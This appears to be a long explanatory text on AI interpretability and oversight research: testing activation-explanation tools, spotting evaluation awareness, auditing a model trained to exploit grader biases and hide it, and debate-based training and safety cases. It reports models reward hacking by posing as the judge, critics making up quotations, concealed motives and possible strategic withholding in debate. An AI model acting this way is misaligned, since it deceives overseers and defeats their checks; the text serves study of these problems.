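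An examiner can leave this question open if they can test the account on the model. It matters more when no test is possible and they have to decide how much to trust what the AI says. On current evidence, an AI's statement about its own internal concepts deserves slightly more weight than a statement about them from an equally capable outsider.

### Changing the activation

The third test is to change the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the account implies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet's first line, which ended in "grab it". The verbalizer's description of the line break mentioned a rabbit, which suggested the model was already planning its rhyme.

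The researchers edited the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a difference, Δ. Then they replaced the model's activation at the line break, *h*, with

*h* + *α*‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where *α* sets the strength of the change. With a strong enough change, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house". The researchers put the success rate at roughly 50%, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat."

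The change may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this objection. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but stated in the system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they edited the description so that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded", the resulting change made odd answers much more common, and had a larger effect than a random change. However, the result depended on small details of the prompt, and the team couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

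Interventions test an account against the original model's behavior, so they can refute it in a way that reconstruction can't. Šekrst and Geld cite an earlier experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers suppressed a feature that seemed to represent Texas and put in one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the first feature had represented something else, the swap would probably have failed.

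A successful intervention can fit several accounts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the reward experiment as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation could equally be a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers. The edit would have the same effect in all three cases.

An intervention can also appear to work for the wrong reason. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three small models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose it, but their explanations almost never mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the part of the model that wrote the explanation had used the expert's opinion without mentioning it.

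Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations that represented which option the expert had named. In the strongest case, the direction recovered the expert's choice almost perfectly, and interfering with it had a clear effect on the explanation, larger than the effect of a random direction of similar shape. This would normally count as a success. Eftekharizadeh then used the same procedure to fit a direction to scrambled labels, and it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect had nothing to do with what the original direction was supposed to represent.

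An examiner should ask for a scrambled version of any intervention as a control, and count only the difference between the two effects. If the intervention shifts the model's answers by 10 points and the scrambled version shifts them by 7, only 3 points support the account. A failed intervention doesn't refute the account on its own, since the model may use the concept at another layer or in another form.

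Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found an example of this in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, using sentences for it to complete such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to". Fifteen features each responded strongly to one name, and removing one made the model less likely to give that name. When Munigety removed all fifteen, the model still answered correctly 98% of the time, so it evidently had other ways of finding the name. The features also stayed active on differently worded or unfamiliar sentences, but their effects there were much weaker. Checking only whether the features' labels fit the new sentences would have missed this change.

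### Suspicions that a model doesn't mention

The tests are harder to interpret when the account is about a belief. Developers want to know whether a model suspects that it is being tested, because it might then behave better than in real use. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports signs of this suspicion in 16% of cases in a test for destructive actions while coding, although the model never voiced it. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations.

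To get these figures, the researchers described the activations at 50 random places in each of the model's responses. They counted a response if an AI grader found a sign of suspicion in any of the 50 descriptions. Since nobody can observe what the model believes, they checked whether the figures moved in the expected direction. Suspicion was generally more common in tests than in real use. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards a pattern associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed them away from it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic, suspicion fell or stayed the same in every one.

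Šekrst and Geld accept that these checks show that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. They object that it might be tracking the artificial wording of the prompts or the format of a benchmark, in which case it would respond to all three manipulations in the same way. Their caution has some support in Anthropic's data, where two of 50 real coding conversations showed signs of suspicion and both were about designing tests. The method may have detected the topic of testing rather than a belief that the conversation was a test.

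The method can also miss suspicion. In a test that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed less suspicion than the model's written response. The model expressed it in only a small part of that long response, and the 50 random places mostly missed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the figures only to compare tests with each other.

A better check would use cases where the rival accounts lead to different predictions, such as a real user pasting in an exam question or a test that looks like ordinary work. If the descriptions mentioned a test only when the prompt was formatted like one, the account would be wrong about what the activation represents.

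### Finding a hidden motive

The autoencoder paper also tried the whole process on a model whose secret the researchers knew. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in the systems that grade AI models during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to find out why the model behaved oddly.

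According to Anthropic, auditors with an autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor noticed an odd behaviour and then found a description linking it to "known reward model biases". The autoencoder had not trained on the documents about the Oxford study, though it started as a copy of a model that had.

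This is an improvement, but the auditors still failed more than five times in six. The choice of layer also mattered, as autoencoders that read a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not the motive behind them. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, have since extended autoencoders to use several layers and positions at once, and reduced the number of false claims. They also found that long training can make autoencoders worse at some auditing tasks, even though it rewards better reconstructions. If a description mentions a hidden motive, an examiner has good reason to investigate, but the absence of such descriptions is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden motive.

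### When an experiment can replace a long argument

An experiment that directly tests an account's conclusion avoids the problem of obfuscated arguments. If the account implies that a pattern will become inactive on some input, but the pattern stays active, the account is wrong, and nobody has to work out which of its supporting claims was false.

This test works only if the reasoning from the account to the prediction is short. "The model is planning to rhyme with 'rabbit'" leads almost immediately to a prediction about what happens if "rabbit" is replaced with "mouse". If an AI needs fifty steps to explain why its account predicts a certain result, those steps may contain an obfuscated argument. The examiner then learns little from a correct prediction, and the AI can blame a failure on one of the steps.

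Several experiments can also make the case for an account more stable, but only if they can fail independently. The verbalizer and the reconstructor start as copies of the same model and train together, so they may share mistakes, and their agreement is weaker evidence than a change in the original model's behavior. Šekrst and Geld suggest using checks that the verbalizer could not have adapted to during training. They also suggest that the AI report what identifies an activation separately from what it claims the activation does, and mark the claim about what it does as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it.

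Even good experiments cover only the inputs that somebody tries, though computers make it possible to try many. If an account fails on one input in 1,000, about 3,000 random inputs give a 95% chance of including at least one failure. The examiner also has to recognise the failure, which is easiest when they built the input and so know the facts. But random inputs come from some collection of texts or simulations, which may not contain the kind of input on which the account fails. The computation that the tools require also limits the search. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens (words or word pieces) for each activation, so reading every activation becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

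Experiments can settle a modest claim, such as what a pattern does on a stated range of inputs, without a long chain of reasoning, but they can't establish that the pattern will never mean something else. Because tests are limited, the examiner should choose inputs on which the account and its most plausible rivals disagree, and have the AI write down its predictions before the tests. Eftekharizadeh took a similar precaution by fixing every measure and control before looking at the final test data, so that nobody could keep changing the experiment until one version succeeded.

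Šekrst and Geld point out that independent checks are scarcest where examiners most need them. Researchers can confirm an account of a planned rhyme by changing the rhyme. But if a deployed model has a hidden goal, nobody planted it or knows what it is, so there may be nothing to compare the account with.

Anthropic gives these tools a supporting role. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains that the company's interpretability team had shifted from trying to understand models completely to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason was that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people learn less from reading their output. Anthropic now runs production monitors that build on tools for translating activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a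 primary line of defence.

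## Testing the procedure on cases where the truth is known

An examiner could question saved copies of an AI, check a sample of leaves, listen to a critic and run experiments on the model, and still not know how often this procedure leads to the wrong verdict. To find out, someone has to run it on accounts they already know to be true or false and count the mistakes.

Researchers have tested debate on questions with known answers from the start, using handwritten digits in 2018 and physics puzzles in 2019 and 2020, but nobody seems to have done so for accounts of internal concepts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results from 2022 onwards. In 2022, short debates between people about reading passages failed to make judges significantly more accurate. Later debates helped when the debaters were skilled people, or when they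 had information that the judge lacked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reported more mixed results when the debaters had no extra information. Most of these experiments used simple debates that hardly split claims, as *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* points out, so a dishonest debater had little room to build a large argument tree.

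### Training against a gullible judge

In the 2026 experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a Gemini model learned to solve competition maths problems. Its main reward was the verdict of a weaker Gemini model that stayed fixed during training. The team had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to persuade the judge instead of solving the problems, a failure researchers call *reward hacking*. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments in which it posed as the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

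In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and earned whatever share of the reward the solution lost. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first row and the last. Two percentage points is a small gain, and the team thought it mattered more that accuracy stayed near its peak. People who train a model without knowing the correct answers can't see when its accuracy starts to fall.

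The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, so the team limited its critiques to 50–150 words. When they weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning, the critic made up quotations from the solution and easily swayed the judge. Letting the first debater reply made the weakened judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate while the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections.

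In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they can tolerate a critic that lies because, after training, they keep only the model's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. The critic succeeds if it pushed the model towards correct answers. An examiner, however, has to decide whether to accept a particular account after reading the critique. A critic that objects persuasively to everything might help train an AI to write better accounts, but it would also lead the examiner to reject true ones.

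This experiment probably could not have detected obfuscated arguments. Competition problems have fairly short solutions, and the judge model could solve about two thirds of them on its own. The correct answers show when the judge made a mistake, but not whether the critic had failed to find the flaw or had failed to explain it in 100 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the word limit may cause the judge to miss subtle flaws.

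One side experiment came closer. The researchers used the correct answers to train the critic, which learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. A critic that can identify a wrong argument but can't show that it is wrong is in much the same position as the honest debater in 2020. But Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was stubborn or inconsistent, and the experiment can't distinguish that explanation from the possibility that the critic couldn't locate the flaw.

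### Choosing the best of many arguments

Training runs are expensive, so in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment tried *best-of-N* selection instead, in which a model writes many answers and keeps the one that the judge rates highest. The group did this for both sides of a debate. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 replies to every critique. Each question therefore required about 52,500 texts and cost roughly $500.

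The main experiments covered 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, picking the solution that a weaker judge rated highest made the answers less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this effect. Picking the most damaging of ten critiques had no clear advantage over using an ordinary one. A round of replies helped with programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs.

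Arcadia Alignment says it can't tell from its data whether a stronger critic is useful, because the sample was too small to detect modest effects and the questions may have been too easy. It had also switched off the debaters' private reasoning to save money, so critics often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them one by one before finding a real mistake. By then the judge had reason to distrust them, and can accept a false solution even though the critic has found the flaw.

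These debates also had no argument trees, which repeatedly split a problem into simpler claims. The group wants to study debates with such trees next. Until it does, its method can't measure what happens when a tree has one false leaf among hundreds of true ones.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, did not change the models and examined only the judge's verdicts. One AI solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also heard from the first AI alone.

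The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected about as many right ones as before. A later write-up, *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), adds maths problems and reports gains in five of eight pairings.

Elasky and colleagues think two conditions explain the difference. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the two pairings that failed, the judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. They treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

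Even the successful judges relied heavily on the critic. For one pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall (the share of a given kind of case that it classifies correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Harder questions may explain some of that drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were largely "rubber stamping". Replies after the first critique added almost nothing.

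The critic in this study could agree with the solution and had no reward for winning. A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this sounded less like debate than like an elaborate grading system. If an honest critic says "this is wrong, but I can't find the mistake", a judge who believes it will reach the right verdict, but a critic that wants to win will say the same thing about a sound argument. The study therefore left out the conflict that makes obfuscated arguments hard to judge.

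Elasky and colleagues scored judges by *macro-F1*, which averages a judge's performance on right and wrong solutions, so that a judge can't do well by always giving the same verdict. In one setting, a judge who accepted every solution would have been correct 60.8% of the time but scored only 0.378. The same commenter worried that this measure favoured debate, since judges who hear only one side tend to agree with it. The team recalculated the results in other ways, and the gains in the successful pairings remained. An examiner can avoid the dispute by separately reporting the share of false accounts accepted and the share of true accounts rejected.

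### Prover-estimator debate in practice

Guan and Hou's experiment was the closest of the 2026 experiments to the problem of obfuscated arguments, because it implemented the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had designed to deal with them. The debates were about multiple-choice questions on long reading passages. A Llama model with about a billion parameters played the prover, a separate copy played the estimator, and stronger AIs checked the leaves.

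Guan and Hou's measurements suggest that training had little effect, although they describe the result as a collapse into uninformative or exploitative strategies. The prover hardly changed from the model they started with, and its average reward stayed mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60% with no clear upward trend. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did little better, although the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds of training.

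In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage. A prover needs to be able to break a true claim into sensible subclaims before it can disguise a false one, and this prover couldn't yet do so. Guan and Hou acknowledge that their trees were too shallow for obfuscation and that they had no measure of it. They recommend teaching the models ordinary debates before testing them on deep trees with hidden flaws.

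The experiment suggests that the protocol may be hard to train, but it's weak evidence about the theorem. Much larger models might manage the task easily.

### People as judges

Studies with AI judges can't reveal the mistakes that human examiners make. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the verdicts of 369 people, who each read one debate about a detective story. Each debate had six speeches, in which one AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for example by making them longer or filling them with jargon.

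The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. Speaking order had a larger effect than the rewriting. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

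Among those who explained their verdicts, people who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Perhaps an examiner should ask which observation each speech rests on. But the study can't show that this would help, because people who are good at such puzzles may look at physical evidence anyway.

Liu and colleagues tested persuasion rather than obfuscation. All the evidence came from one short story, and the truthful side could point to any part of it. Carro and colleagues found that people's accuracy rose to 57.6%, but their debates lasted only three rounds, which is too few to lay out an argument that rests on hundreds of separate claims. The AIs in those debates also had instructions not to concede and to treat winning as the main objective.

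A test of examiners also has to score their verdicts, because their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Recchia and colleagues found that people became more confident in an AI's answers, including wrong ones, after researching them online.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

Irving complained in 2025, before the 2026 studies appeared, that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. He wrote this in a comment on his post with Brown-Cohen, and added that too little practical work had gone into the details of the problem as a result.

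Barnes agreed and proposed a different standard. She wanted researchers to use well-trained, well-informed judges who engage deeply with each debate, and to ask whether those judges get the right answer "with very high reliability". Most studies test whether debate beats some alternative by a statistically significant margin. That takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving replied that he had recently told Pfau much the same thing, and that a high standard had set Barnes's experiments apart from some of the later ones.

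In the 2026 results, Google DeepMind's debate training clearly beat the alternative, but at its peak the model still got a quarter of the problems wrong. A modest improvement can be valuable in training, where it applies to millions of answers. Pfau suggested judging debate by the resources it needs to make models more reliable on questions that nobody can easily check. But Barnes's standard is better suited to an examiner deciding whether to leave a model in charge of a waterworks, who has only one explanation to judge.

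No published study seems to have repeated the 2020 experiments with expert debaters and deep argument trees. The UK AI Security Institute still lists small trial follow-up experiments as work for other researchers to take on. Its safety case sketch also leaves open whether obfuscated arguments emerge as predicted. No published experiment seems to have had two sides debate what an internal concept means.

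### A test with planted concepts

To test the examination of accounts, researchers need models whose concepts they already know. They could simulate the waterworks, so that they always know whether the water is safe, and train small models with an extra penalty that forces a chosen quantity, W, to follow a rule they choose. W would follow the actual safety of the water in every kind of case in half of the models, while in the other half it would follow the sensor readings in exactly one kind, such as lead from old pipes.

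The researchers would then have to change W and confirm that the model's plans change as expected, with a scrambled version as a control. They would need this test because the model might store W, as the penalty requires, but never use it.

Each examiner would receive an account claiming that W means "the water is safe", supported by 4, 16, 64 or 256 leaves, one for each kind of case in the simulation. True and false accounts need the same lengths, or examiners could learn to reject the long ones. For the false accounts, an AI would try many versions on practice examiners and keep the ones those examiners accepted. New examiners, who don't know what share of the accounts is false, would take the final test. Half of them should hear the critic first, because speaking order made a large difference in Liu and colleagues' results.

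The most important part of the design is what the debaters know. For a false account to count as an obfuscated argument, the researchers should tell both sides whether the account is true, without telling them which kind of case is the exception. They should also limit how often each side can run the model, because a critic with unlimited runs could try every kind of case.

A second set of examinations would be identical except that the critic knows where the exception is. If examiners accept the false accounts in the first set but reject them in the second, they were fooled because nobody could find the exception. If they accept them in both, they have some other problem, such as believing whoever sounds more confident. None of the 2026 experiments included this comparison, so we can learn little about obfuscation from their judges' mistakes.

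Suppose an examiner can check 23 leaves, judges each of them correctly, and accepts the account if all 23 are true. With one false leaf, the two extremes look like this:

| Leaves in the account | False accounts accepted if the critic has no idea where the flaw is | False accounts accepted if the critic can name the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% |
| 64 | 64% | 0% |
| 256 | 91% | 0% |

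Results from a real test would probably fall between the two columns, and where they fell would show how much the critic helps at each length. An average over all lengths would hide the differences between them. For example, the middle column averages 39%, although the procedure works perfectly on short accounts and hardly at all on long ones.

The researchers also need to count rejections of true accounts, since an examiner who rejects everything never accepts a false one. They could also record the examiner's probability after every leaf. In the same discussion with Irving, Barnes said that what matters is how quickly a judge exploring the tree gains evidence about which side is dishonest. Two procedures might reach the same verdicts, one after 20 leaves and the other after 200.

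Examiners who do well on planted concepts could still do much worse on concepts that a model developed by itself. The researchers wrote the rule for W in ordinary language, so a short and accurate account of it must exist, but a concept that a model developed may have no such account. A bad result would be easier to interpret than a good one, because examiners who can't handle a concept that people designed are unlikely to do better with a stranger one.

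### How many trials the test needs

Suppose examiners reject all 60 of the false accounts at one length. A procedure that wrongly accepts 5% of false accounts would still produce this result about 4.6% of the time, since 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046. The researchers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 5%.

In general, *n* trials without an error rule out an error rate of *p* or more, at 95% confidence, when

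(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

For a limit of 1%, *n* must be at least 299. If one error occurs, the researchers need 473 trials to support the same limit.

These numbers apply separately to each length and to each kind of mistake. Four lengths, with true and false accounts at each, make eight groups. Even with no mistakes, the researchers would need 480 examinations to show that every group's error rate is below about 5%, and 2,392 to show that it is below 1%. At two hours each, the larger test would take nearly 4,800 hours of examiners' time. A high standard frees researchers from running many shallow debates, as Barnes hoped, when a procedure is bad. Proving that a procedure is very good still takes many deep debates.

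Finding a serious weakness takes far fewer trials. If examiners accept half of the false accounts with 256 leaves, the chance that they make no mistake in ten trials is less than 1 in 1,000. It makes sense to start with a few of the longest accounts, and to run the large test only if the procedure passes.

The calculation assumes the trials are independent. Sixty accounts of one planted concept may all succeed or fail for the same reason, so the researchers need many different concepts and models, and more than one or two examiners. The results also apply only to AIs that try about as hard to deceive as the one in the test. A more capable AI, or one with more practice against examiners, might fool them with false accounts more often.

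### What a developer would have to show

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* works out what such an argument would need if a developer had trained an AI through debate to be honest. The AI in the sketch does research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take a person one to three weeks. It works in an isolated data centre, which the developers reset after each batch of questions. The developer has to defend four claims:

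1. Training has taught the AI to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. An AI that plays the game well gives correct answers, apart from a small share of errors.
3. The share of errors stays small while the AI is in use.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim fails if the AI deliberately avoids some strategies, so that training never reinforces them. For instance, it might always withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. The sketch includes ideas for ruling this out but no robust method.

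Obfuscated arguments threaten the second claim. The developer must prove that the debate reaches nearly the same conclusion as a judge who worked through the whole argument tree, and must also show that working through the tree would lead to the truth. To check the judges' part in this, the sketch suggests trial debates on questions with known answers, much like the tests in this section. It lists two weaknesses of such trials, which are that people who judge well in mathematics may judge badly where nobody can check the answer, and that it's unclear how small their errors need to be.

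To support the third claim, the developer would keep training the AI through debate while it does its work. For the fourth, they would estimate how many bad actions a disaster requires and compare that with how many the AI could take. The sketch cautiously treats every error as if the AI had chosen it to do the most harm. An AI that takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 1% would make about 100 errors, so the argument holds only if a disaster requires considerably more than 100 bad actions.

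The authors don't think anyone could make this case convincingly with current techniques. Their argument also covers only uses in which a few mistakes do little damage. It doesn't cover using a model to run a town's water supply, because a single plan that exploits the exception in W could poison people before anyone could retrain the model.
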